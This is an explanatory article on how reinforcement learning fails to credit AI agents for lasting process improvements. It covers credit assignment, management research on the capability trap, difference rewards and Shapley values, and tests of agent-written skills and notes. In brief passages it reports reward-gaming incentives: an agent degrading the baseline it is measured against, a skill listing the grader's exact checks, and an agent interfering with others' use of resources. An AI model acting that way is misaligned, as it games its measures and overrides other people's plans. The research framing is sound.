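# Rewarding AI agents for lasting process improvements rather than episodic task success

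## Why lasting improvements go unrewarded

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as reading files, running commands, writing code and sending messages. Developers train agents largely by rewarding success on single tasks, but some of the most useful things an agent can do pay off only after the task is over. An agent that repairs a faulty script or leaves a clear note for whoever comes next makes later work quicker, yet under the usual scoring it earns nothing for this and may even lower its score. The problem of crediting such work is older than AI agents, and management researchers had described it in some detail by 2001.

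The training method is reinforcement learning. Developers let the agent attempt a task, give the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and then adjust the agent's policy so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action the agent might take in a given situation. In a language-model agent, the policy is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

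An episode is the stretch of activity over which developers score an agent's actions together, usually one task. If the agent takes n actions in an episode and receives reward r₁ after the first, r₂ after the second and so on, training pushes the policy towards the highest expected value of

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Many versions also multiply each reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so later rewards count less. With or without discounting, the sum stops at the last action of the episode. A lasting improvement is a change that persists after the episode and alters how later tasks go, such as a tool, a note, a test, a workflow or an edit to the agent itself. Its benefits come after rₙ, so R does not include them.

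### A repair that costs 20 minutes

Suppose an agent imports data files for a company using a script that has a fault. The agent can work around the fault by hand, or it can spend 20 extra minutes repairing the script, which shortens each of the next 50 import tasks by 2 minutes. The repair takes 20 minutes and saves 50 × 2 = 100, a net gain of 80 minutes. It breaks even at the tenth later task.

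Suppose the reward for each task is minus the number of minutes it took. An attempt that includes the repair scores 20 points lower than one that does not, so training makes the repair less likely. The reward is accurate for that one import, which did take 20 minutes longer.

The 100 saved minutes are spread across the rewards of the 50 later episodes, 2 minutes in each. There they reinforce whatever the agent did in those episodes, which had nothing to do with the repair. In one common form of training, even this misplaced credit disappears. Developers have the agent attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt starts with the repaired script, every attempt is 2 minutes faster and the saving cancels out. Often the later episodes are no faster at all, because developers start each one from a fresh copy of the environment. The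 repaired script is then gone by the time the next task begins, and an agent that kept repairing it would spend 20 minutes every time without saving any time in later episodes.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions to reward or penalise for a later outcome. It is already hard within one long task. With lasting improvements, the action and the outcome occur in different episodes, and the usual methods do not link the two.

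The example favours the repair because it assumes a fixed number of later tasks and a fixed saving on each. If the company switches to a new file format after only eight more imports, the repair saves 16 minutes but still loses 4 overall, so the reward was right to penalise it, though only by accident. A flat bonus for repairs wouldn't solve the problem, because it would give the same reward for a fix that helps 50 tasks as for one that helps none.

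Process supervision would not solve the problem either, despite the similar name. It means scoring the intermediate steps of a task, such as each line of a mathematical proof, whereas outcome supervision scores only the final result. The feedback is more detailed, but it still concerns the current task. A grader who checked each step of the import might confirm that the agent had edited the script correctly, or might penalize the repair as a detour, since the file would have loaded without it. Either way, the score would not include the 50 later imports. A grader could guess at their value and score the step accordingly, but that would require forecasting other tasks rather than just checking the steps of this one.

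### The capability trap in firms

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked why companies so seldom get lasting results from improvement programmes that are known to work. For example, firms that seriously committed to Total Quality Management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of defects, outperformed their competitors, yet fewer than 10% of the Fortune 1000 had well-developed programmes. Over a decade, they and their colleagues conducted more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built simulation models from them. They came to think that the trouble lay in how any improvement effort competes with daily work for the same people's hours, and that the choice of method mattered little.

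In their model, the output of a process is the time people spend working multiplied by the capability of the process, for instance usable units per hour of labour. Capability is a stock that investment builds up and neglect runs down, because machines wear and procedures go out of date. Working 20% longer each week might raise output by 20%, but only while the overtime lasts, whereas an hour spent improving capability raises the output of every later hour until the gain erodes. But that gain takes a few months to arrive for something as simple as the yield of machines in a job shop, and several years or more for something as complicated as product development.

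When output falls short of management's target, managers can press people to work more or to improve the process. Repenning and Sterman call these the Work Harder and Work Smarter loops. Working more closes the gap quickly. Improving the process also closes it, but after a delay and with some risk, since an improvement team may miss the root cause or the new tool may disappoint. When a line serving an important customer breaks down, sensible managers get it running and use overtime until the shipment is out, instead of sending the crew on a reliability course. They should make up the lost improvement time afterwards, but Repenning and Sterman repeatedly saw managers fail to do so.

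The reason is that working hours are limited. Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, any further working time has to come out of maintenance, training and documentation. This is the Shortcuts loop. At first it seems harmless, because capability takes a while to decay, so output rises and the gap closes. Then the neglected machines start to fail, the gap reopens, and the pressure rises again, leaving even less time for improvement. This wider cycle is called the Reinvestment loop. It can also work in the firm's favour, since improving a process frees up time to improve it further, but in most of the organisations studied it made things worse. A firm caught in this decline is in the capability trap, where people work ever harder to hold output steady and have no time for the repairs that would let them stop.

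In simulations of a hypothetical process, extra work effort first raises performance and later drags it below where it began, while extra improvement effort first lowers performance and then raises it permanently. The import script follows the second pattern, with a net loss of 20 minutes at the end of the first task, break-even after ten more tasks, and a net saving of 80 minutes after fifty. A reward calculated at the end of the first task counts only the initial loss.

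One of the cases closely resembles the agent's position. A product development organisation wanted to build a "bookshelf" of reusable designs and software. An engineering manager told the researchers that engineers who skipped the documentation finished their own projects sooner, but that this kept the firm from achieving the reuse it wanted in the long run. The engineers were responding to the objectives they had, an example of a well-studied tendency in economics for workers to shift their effort towards whatever an employer can measure.

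Repenning and Sterman explain why managers mostly fail to notice all this. Suppose a department is short by six hours of productive work per person per week, and the manager presses the staff to do more. They find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and quietly take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and naturally concludes that people had been slacking, which overstates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When capability declines months later, the cause is long past and the decline looks like more slacking. Repenning and Sterman call this the self-confirming attribution error. Promotion makes it worse, because firms advance people who rescue troubled projects, and those people go on to favour others like themselves. The paper's title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

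Two firms in the study escaped the trap. In 1991, Du Pont found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the leaders of its industry, and that its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. A Du Pont team modelled the problem and turned the model into a role-playing game, in which staff could experience the early dip and the later recovery in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by 20% on average at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants outside the programme.

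BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, took up the same approach in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, and a manager judging by those figures would have had good reason to stop. Management had learned from the game to expect early results to worsen, and carried on. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team ended the flaring of butane with a fix that took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years.

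The programme may account for only part of these gains. Plants were not randomly assigned to it, so the better-run ones may have joined first. The Lima workforce also spent part of the period under an announced closure, which can make people more focused even without the game. The diagnosis has broader support than the remedy, since Repenning and Sterman report seeing the same dynamics in almost every organisation they studied, although they rely heavily on interviews and their own interpretation of them.

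An agent in training is in some ways worse placed than the engineers in these firms. An engineer will face the same broken process again tomorrow, which is a reason to fix it whatever the bonus scheme, but single-episode reward gives the agent no such reason. The slide can also start without a missed target, because every policy update pushes the agent towards a higher score per task. The agent may still repair the script if its user asks or if habits learned from human writing incline it to, but the reward discourages the repair.

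Unlike the managers, developers can log every action and every minute, so they can find the four hidden hours. But someone still has to read the log with later tasks in mind. A developer who compares two agents by minutes per task, each time on a fresh copy of the environment, will pick the one that never repairs anything.

### Longer tasks, more left behind

All this mattered less when agents could do only short jobs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed tracking progress by the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, the nonprofit evaluator behind that paper, publishes its running measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks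 could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The length of task on METR's original plot doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, and the November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

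The exact hours are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth is what matters for lasting improvements, because an agent that answers a question in two minutes leaves little behind, while one that does many hours' worth of professional work inside a company's own code leaves scripts, settings and notes that other agents and people will run into for months.

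The horizon figures do not cover any of that residue. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and it treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This is a reasonable way to measure how difficult a task an agent can handle. Such tasks are also convenient for training. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as the summary by Newsroom America notes. The value of the import repair is slow to confirm because it takes ten further imports just to recover the effort spent on the repair.

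## Defining and estimating what a change contributed

To credit the import repair properly, a developer has to compare the 50 later imports with the same 50 imports as they would have gone with the script left alone. The contribution of a change is that difference, less its cost:

C = E[later outcomes with the change] − E[later outcomes without it] − cost

E stands for the expected value, since neither course of events is certain in advance. For a change that saves time, the formula can be broken down further:

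C = Σ (u · s · dᵏ⁻¹ − h) − c, summed over later tasks k = 1 to N

Here u is the share of later tasks that use the change, s is the minutes saved per use while the change is new, d is the fraction of that saving that remains from one task to the next, h is the average harm to other work per task, and c is the time spent making the change. With full use, a steady saving and no harm, the formula gives the 80 minutes of the original example. If only 80% of imports go through the script, and the saving shrinks by 2% with each task as the files gradually change, the net gain falls to about 31 minutes. If the repaired script also drops a field that the billing staff must restore by hand, taking an average of half a minute per import, only 6 minutes remain.

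People who evaluate social programmes make similar deductions. The University of Hong Kong calls the benefit that would have occurred anyway "deadweight", and also lists displacement, attribution and drop-off (the fading of a benefit over time). These deductions can be very coarse. *Appendix 5. SROI Filters*, from the Australian government agency NIAA, deducts 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% depending on how large a part other organisations played.

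### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is what would have happened without the change, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Suppose a maintainer would have repaired the script anyway after 15 imports. Only those 15 would have been slow, so the agent saved 30 minutes of task time, not 100, and its net saving is 10 minutes after subtracting the 20 it spent. If the repair would also have taken the maintainer 20 minutes, the net gain is 30 minutes, or more if the maintainer's time is worth more than the agent's. Rewarding the agent relative to this baseline also gives it a reason to make the baseline worse, if it can.

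Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, show the same dependence on the baseline in a small grid world, where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. They divided the credit for a successful 13-step run among its steps. When the baseline was an agent that moves at random, nearly every step received a similar share, because one wrong step would have spoiled the run. When the baseline was an agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost nothing, and the credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and the few moves this agent would have got wrong.

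For training, Li and colleagues use the agent's usual behaviour as the baseline, so an agent that always repairs broken scripts is counted as contributing nothing when it repairs one more. They prove that the average direction of learning is the same under any baseline policy, so this does no harm in training. But a company that wants to know what the repairs were worth needs a different baseline.

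### Several agents, one result

Later tasks often benefit from the work of several agents at once. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied this problem in data networks, where a router that sends its own packets down the cheapest path can slow down everyone else's. In their simulations, costs per packet were up to 32% higher with such routers than with routers that learned from a difference reward:

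Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

G(z) is the performance of the whole system given everything that happened. The second term is the system's performance in an altered history where agent i's action and everything it affected are set to a fixed neutral value such as zero. Agent i's action cannot change this term, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* generalizes this by allowing the subtracted term to be anything that does not depend on the agent's own action.

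Rewarding every agent with G would also align them with the system, but each agent's reward would vary with what all the others did. The subtraction in the difference reward removes much of that noise. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested this on the bar problem, in which many simulated agents choose nights to visit a bar that is best when moderately full. Learning from the shared reward took 5 times as long as learning from the difference reward in one version, and more than 30 times as long in another.

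Wolpert and Tumer call the altered history "fictional" because it need not be one that could have happened. They count this as a strength, since nobody has to work out how the others would have reacted. It also means that the difference reward may not equal the contribution. In the case where the maintainer would step in after 15 imports, suppose the neutral history is one in which nobody ever repairs the script, and the sum excludes the maintainer's own time. The agent's repair then scores 100 − 20 = 80. Leaving the script alone scores 70, because the maintainer then speeds up the last 35 imports. The 10-minute difference between these scores is correct, so the agent still learns to prefer the repair, even though 80 greatly overstates what the agent contributed.

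A careless implementation loses that property. If it removes only the agent's repair from the record, the maintainer stays idle, just as when the repair left nothing to fix. Repairing then scores 80 and leaving the script alone scores 0, so the reward favours the repair even if the maintainer was due after five imports and the repair was a net loss.

Developers now apply the same subtraction to teams of language-model agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives each agent the team's reward minus the reward the team gets without that agent's part. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) removed one agent's findings and had another agent rewrite the report. The paper notes that the drop in quality also depended on how well the second agent coped with an unfamiliar gap in its input.

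Difference rewards are a poor way to divide credit when either contribution would have been enough on its own. Suppose agent A repairs the import script while agent B, unaware of this, corrects the export program that produced the faulty files. Either repair alone saves 100 minutes, and both together still save 100. Without A, B's repair would have saved the same 100 minutes, so A's difference reward is 0, and by the same reasoning so is B's. Deducting 20 minutes for each repair leaves both agents with a score of −20, even though their work saved the company 60 minutes overall.

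The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could have joined:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all groups S that exclude agent i. Here v(S) is the value group S produces, |S| is its size and n is the number of agents. With two agents there are two orders to average, as *Shapley-Coop* (2025) does for a pair of language-model agents. A adds 100 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 50, and B's is the same. Shapley values always add up to the total value. After costs, each agent is left with 30.

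Whether difference rewards or Shapley values are better depends on the purpose. Because B also repaired the script, A's repair wasted 20 minutes, and A's difference reward of −20 discourages it. If A stops repairing, B's difference reward rises to 80 and the duplication ends. If both stop at once, however, the script stays broken until one of them starts again. Shapley values are fairer for dividing a bonus, but they are worse for deciding who should do the work because they would keep both agents repairing.

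Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since the number of possible groups doubles with each added contributor and passes a million at 20. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) treats the full calculation as intractable for agent teams and instead removes one agent at a time. That method again produces zeros in the two-repair case. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) stresses that an agent's contribution depends on which other agents are present, and that the Shapley value is only one way to average over those cases.

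Rules for assigning credit can discourage people from reusing existing work. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) consider a creator who can reach the same result by several routes, such as building on an existing library or writing everything anew. They study rules, such as the Shapley value, that hand out exactly the total value, give nothing to anyone who contributed nothing, and give no extra credit for overlapping contributions. They prove that credit under any such rule cannot depend on the unused routes, and that the creator's most rewarding route can be the worst one for everyone else. In their proof, the creator produces a tiny value alone on one route. On the other, a colleague's earlier work supplies a large value and the creator adds nothing. The creator takes the first route because only that one earns them credit.

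An agent rewarded this way could have reason to write its own poor import tool even when a colleague's good one was available. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that splitting the reward equally among everyone whose work could have contributed by any route removes this incentive, but it also rewards people for work that nobody used.

### Rewarding readiness for future tasks

Instead of waiting for later tasks, a developer can reward the agent for leaving its surroundings in a state from which many tasks would be easy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, proposed this to stop agents from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They reasoned that side effects matter because someone may want to do something else in the same place afterwards. At the end of the current task, the agent receives an auxiliary reward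 for the state s it leaves behind:

r(s) = β · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and β sets the weight of future tasks relative to the current one. Each future task is to reach some goal state. If the quickest way there takes n steps, the task's value Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. During the current task, the agent receives the same quantity multiplied by 1 − γ.

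This reward would favour the import repair. If γ is 0.99 per minute and the repair cuts an import from 30 minutes to 28, the value of a future import rises from 0.740 to 0.755.

The future-task reward also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. In the Sushi test, a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and once the customer has eaten it, no future task can involve it. An agent with the future-task reward took a longer path so that it could move the dish off the belt. It did this in every episode when it computed the values exactly, and 0.64 times per episode on average when a neural network estimated them. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. It can arise even in a world with two states, where the old state irreversibly gives way to the new one unless the agent prevents it. With γ at 0.99, the agent gains by preventing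 the change as long as future tasks that need the old state are more than about a hundredth as probable as those that need the new one. For the same reason, an agent could interfere with a colleague who wants to retire an old file format.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's state with the state s′ that a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, would have reached in the same number of steps. The agent gets the reward for a future task only when both it and an imaginary agent starting from s′ have reached the goal. If the environment is deterministic, the value becomes the smaller of the two:

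Vᵢ(s, s′) = min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

If the customer would have eaten the dish anyway, a future task that needs the dish has zero value from s′, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline policy. In Sushi, the interference rate fell to zero with exact values and to 0.05 per episode with the neural network. In a separate test, the agent still avoided the vase about as well as before.

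However, the same minimum cancels the reward for repairing the script. If nobody does anything, the script stays broken, so the value of a future import is capped at 0.740 however good the repair. This version therefore serves its aim of preventing damage, because it can penalise an agent for breaking a script, but it cannot reward one for fixing it. Rewarding the full difference between the two states would credit the agent for the repair, but also for taking the customer's sushi. Separating the two cases requires a judgement about whose plans the change overrides, which neither version of the formula includes.

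Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline policy to the designer, but they show that its starting point matters. In one example, an agent opens its front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the baseline restarts from the agent's latest position, the broken vase counts as the default once the door is open, and the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore start the baseline at the beginning of the episode.

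### Estimating the difference

A randomised holdout is the most dependable way to estimate what would have happened without a change. Each later import uses either the repaired script or the old one, chosen at random. Difficult files are equally likely to land in either group, so the difference between the two average times estimates how much time the repair saves.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, used this method on skills, which are procedures an agent has saved for later tasks. In each of 12 trials, they included each skill with a probability of 0.4 and ran the agent on 15 tasks, for a total of 180 runs per model. They compared the success rate with and without each skill. Because they drew each skill independently, the same runs tested the whole library. Researchers can test single memory entries in much the same way, by deleting them.

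Holdouts also fit into training that compares a group of attempts at the same task. In *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026) randomly gave or withheld each skill within the group, so attempts with and without it shared the same task and the same version of the agent.

A before-and-after comparison takes fewer resources, but it counts the effects of any other changes as part of the repair's contribution. The files may have become simpler, or the developers may have updated the agent. Zhu and colleagues give older comparisons less weight because a skill that once helped may become redundant as the agent improves. The agent may also remember earlier tasks, so *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a test suite still under development, runs its skill comparisons both with and without memory. A before-and-after comparison also leaves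 out the fix that the maintainer would have made later, because that fix doesn't affect the times recorded before the repair. It would therefore show 2 minutes saved on all 50 imports.

Logs of ordinary use are even more likely to mislead, because the agent decides when to open a saved note and may do so mostly on easy tasks or mostly when it is already in trouble. Cho and Park's *Skill Following* (2026) controlled for differences in difficulty by running each task both with and without the skill library. Zhang's *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) recounts that the agent succeeded more often on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on tasks where it did not, but that on the tasks where it retrieved one, it did worse with the library than without it.

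Even paired runs can give a misleading estimate if the analyst keeps only the tasks in which the agent used the skill. Zhang gives an example in which every run has a 50% chance of success and the skill has no effect, but the agent opens it only in runs that are going to succeed. Runs that used the skill then always succeed, while their separately run partners succeed half the time, so the useless skill appears to add 50 percentage points. Randomising whether the skill is available and counting every task, including those in which the agent ignored it, guards against this error.

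More elaborate statistics do not reliably correct the bias in non-randomised data. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the experience of 15 online platforms, cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora. Researchers there compared the experimental result with estimates from a range of methods for non-randomised data. The estimates of the long-term effect were often biased and sometimes had the wrong direction. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can substitute for a well-run long experiment, although most platforms run short ones and predict the long-term effects.

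Randomisation is vulnerable to spillover between the groups. If the repaired script sits in a shared folder, the holdout imports will use it too, and the measured saving will be too low. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes a similar case on platforms where creators receive feedback from viewers. If half of each creator's viewers have a new feature, every creator gets the same mixture of viewers, and the measured effect on creators is zero whatever the true effect. The maintainer could also cause the opposite error by not bothering to fix the old script once a working copy exists. The holdout would then stay slow for all 50 imports, and the measured saving would be too high.

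One remedy is to switch the change on and off for everyone over successive periods, a design called a switchback. It works only without carryover, the term *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) uses for effects that persist from one period into the next. In the simulations of *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026), strong carryover reversed the sign of the estimate. Switching between two versions of a script is fairly easy, but switching a note on and off is much harder once agents have read it and copied it into their own files.

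### Why 50 tasks are too few

Suppose import times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, because some files are much harder than others. The number of tasks needed in each group to detect a saving of δ minutes is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 100 / 4 = 392

where σ is the standard deviation. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real saving of that size. The test therefore needs 784 imports in all, almost 16 times as many as the repair will ever serve. A repair that saved 10 minutes per import would need only about 16 in each group.

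With the 50 imports split evenly, the standard error of the estimated saving is 10 × √(2/25), or about 2.8 minutes, which is larger than the saving. About one time in four, the repaired script would appear slower than the broken one. The holdout also forgoes 50 of the 100 minutes the repair could have saved, because 25 imports stay on the old script. *SQR* (2018), which sets out principles for online experiments, warns that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything from them, and advises running one only with a clear question in mind.

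Running each import twice, once with each script, removes most of the variation between files. If the two times have a correlation of 0.9, about 39 pairs are enough. But at roughly half an hour per import, evaluating a repair with a net value of 80 minutes would take 39 extra runs and nearly 20 hours of agent time.

### Pooling over many changes

When the saving from a single repair is too uncertain to measure, a developer can still estimate the average saving across a hundred repairs. With 50 imports for each repair, split evenly, each group has 2,500 imports and the standard error of the average saving falls to 0.28 minutes, so an average saving of 2 minutes would be unmistakable. The developer could then decide whether repairs of this kind are worth encouraging, or compare two agents by the repairs they tend to make.

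The average saving is not enough to tell good repairs from useless ones. If half of them save 4 minutes and half save nothing, the average is still 2 minutes, and a reward based on it would be the same for both kinds. The individual estimates vary more than noise alone would produce, which shows that the repairs differ. But each estimate has an error of 2.8 minutes, so the best guess for any one repair should move only about a third of the way from the average towards its own estimate. A repair that appears to save 5 minutes would count as saving 3.

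Pooling over similar tasks has the same limits. In the skill experiments, the estimate for one skill on one task had a standard deviation of up to 0.29, on a scale where 1 means certain success. Wang and colleagues reduced this to about 0.10 by averaging over the eight most similar tasks. But they also found many skills that helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so these skills looked harmless when their effects cancelled over a broad mix of tasks. Pooling also cannot separate the effects of changes that always arrive together. When Zhu and colleagues gave or withheld all the retrieved skills as a bundle instead of one by one, success on simulated household tasks fell from 78.1% to 61.7%, because their system could no longer identify which skills to keep. Even with separate randomisation, their estimate that one skill raised the success rate by 0.07 was based on 310 comparisons.

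Noise matters less when training an agent than when judging a particular repair. It slows learning, but reward errors with no consistent direction average out over thousands of episodes. Bias remains however many repairs the developers pool. For example, if every broken script has a maintainer who would have fixed it after 15 imports, and the developers' baseline leaves that out, each repair gets credit for 70 minutes too many.

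## Whether what agents leave behind helps later work

The repair in the import example was assumed to work. Since early 2026, several research groups have tested whether the skills, notes and code that agents leave behind improve later work. Skills written by people often help a great deal, but what agents write for later use has mostly made no measurable difference in these tests, and in some it has made later work worse.

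### Skills

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the 87 tasks in *SkillsBench* with and without skills that people had written. Each skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts or reference files. The tasks come from eight fields, including finance and cybersecurity, and nearly all would take a specialist more than an hour. Each skill had to cover a class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to the task. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

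For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had agents write the skills. One agent read the task, looked through its files, and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A new agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Agent-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
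| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did better with no skills than with skills they had written themselves. A few of the runs with agent-written skills are missing, but too few to explain the drop.

To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small number of runs with large differences. In 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini, the second agent never opened the skills. An unopened file should not change the result, so this explains why the skills didn't help but not why success fell by 11 points. Claude Code sometimes used up the run writing the skill. On one file-conversion task, the first agent had already produced a correct file but, following its instructions, did not submit it.

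Other skills did harm because the second agent relied on them. One, for finding the mass of a scanned object, wrongly gave the coordinates as millimetres, which made the answer wrong by a factor of 1,000. Li and colleagues later changed the scoring to accept that reading as well, so this failure was partly due to the benchmark. In the clearest success, the skill listed the exact items that the scoring program would check. That list was specific to one task, and a developer who measured the skill's benefit on the same task would have rewarded it highly. A fair test requires later tasks that the skill's writer has not seen.

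The experiment put the agents that wrote the skills at a disadvantage. They had not done the task, whereas an agent that repairs the import script has just run an import. They also never learned whether their advice worked, and they were not trained on how well the second agent did. The size of the harm also depends on the set-up. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, describes an earlier version of SkillsBench with 86 tasks and seven combinations, in which agent-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points on average.

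Other tests have also failed to find a benefit. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested generated skills on 56 data-science tasks with nine model configurations. The skills did not significantly improve performance over giving the task alone, and a control text of the same length did about as well. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment management, agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of runs, excluding one model, but rarely became more accurate. Rewarding an agent each time another agent opens its skill would therefore have mostly rewarded skills that did not improve accuracy.

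*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for skills drawn from records of earlier attempts. These skills beat another way of storing workflows by 6.06 points in matched comparisons. In 65.7% of the classified cases, the skill worked by steadying the agent's procedure, and in only 4.5% by supplying a missing fact. The skills failed when they rested on brittle assumptions or when the new situation did not match the old one.

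Even good skills can interfere with each other. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three human-written skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The most exhaustive documentation added only 0.7 points, and agents did worse with skills than without them on 13 of the 87 tasks. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that success dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load and pick out the useful ones among irrelevant ones. Each skill added to a library can make the others harder to find, and testing a skill on its own does not measure this effect.

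### Notes for later agents

Many programmers leave instructions for agents in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a project's code repository. Agents read the file at the start of every session. Makers of coding agents recommend the practice, and several offer a command that has the agent write the file.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested these files with four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The agents attempted 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had already written such a file.

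Agent-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, but chance could easily produce these differences. The files also raised the cost of each task by 20% and 23%, increases that chance could not explain. The developers' own files raised success by 2.4%, which could also be due to chance, and raised costs by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which raised the cost. Nearly all the files written by three of the four models described how the project was laid out, but these descriptions did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Files written by stronger models were no better overall.

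Gloaguen and colleagues ran each agent once per task and judged success only by whether the tests passed. A file that tells agents to use the company's naming rules could be useful and still show no benefit on that measure. The cost result may not hold everywhere. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Codex agents with context files took less time and processed less text.

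A file that agents read in every session takes up time in every session, while the script repair does not. Suppose the agent writes down a workaround for the faulty import script instead of repairing it, and the workaround saves 2 minutes on each of the 50 imports. Reading and following the file adds half a minute to every task, and the company's agents do 200 other tasks in the same period. The file then saves 100 minutes but adds 125. A test on imports alone would show a net saving of 75 minutes, and a reward based on that test would encourage more such files.

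### Code that passes today's tests

The extra work that code creates later falls on whoever has to change it next. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured that extra work with human developers, almost all professionals. In the first phase, 76 developers added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with AI assistants. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI help.

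The second group took a median of 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on code written without AI. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the trial does not rule out a slowdown of about a fifth. Code quality scores did not differ significantly either.

The lack of a significant difference here is weak evidence that there is none. Borg and colleagues aimed for 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect. They also did not assign AI use at random in the first phase. Developers who already liked AI assistants used them, so the two sets of programs came from different kinds of people. The trial took place in late 2024, before autonomous agents were common, and participants mostly used code completion and chat.

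The results are less reassuring when agents extend agent-written code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) started with 1,377 programming tasks from existing benchmarks. They removed the bodies of the functions each task involved and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewritten versions that passed the old tests but did not yet solve the original task. An agent then attempted that task twice, once from the human code and once from the rewritten code. Both versions would have received the maximum reward if it had been based on the old tests.

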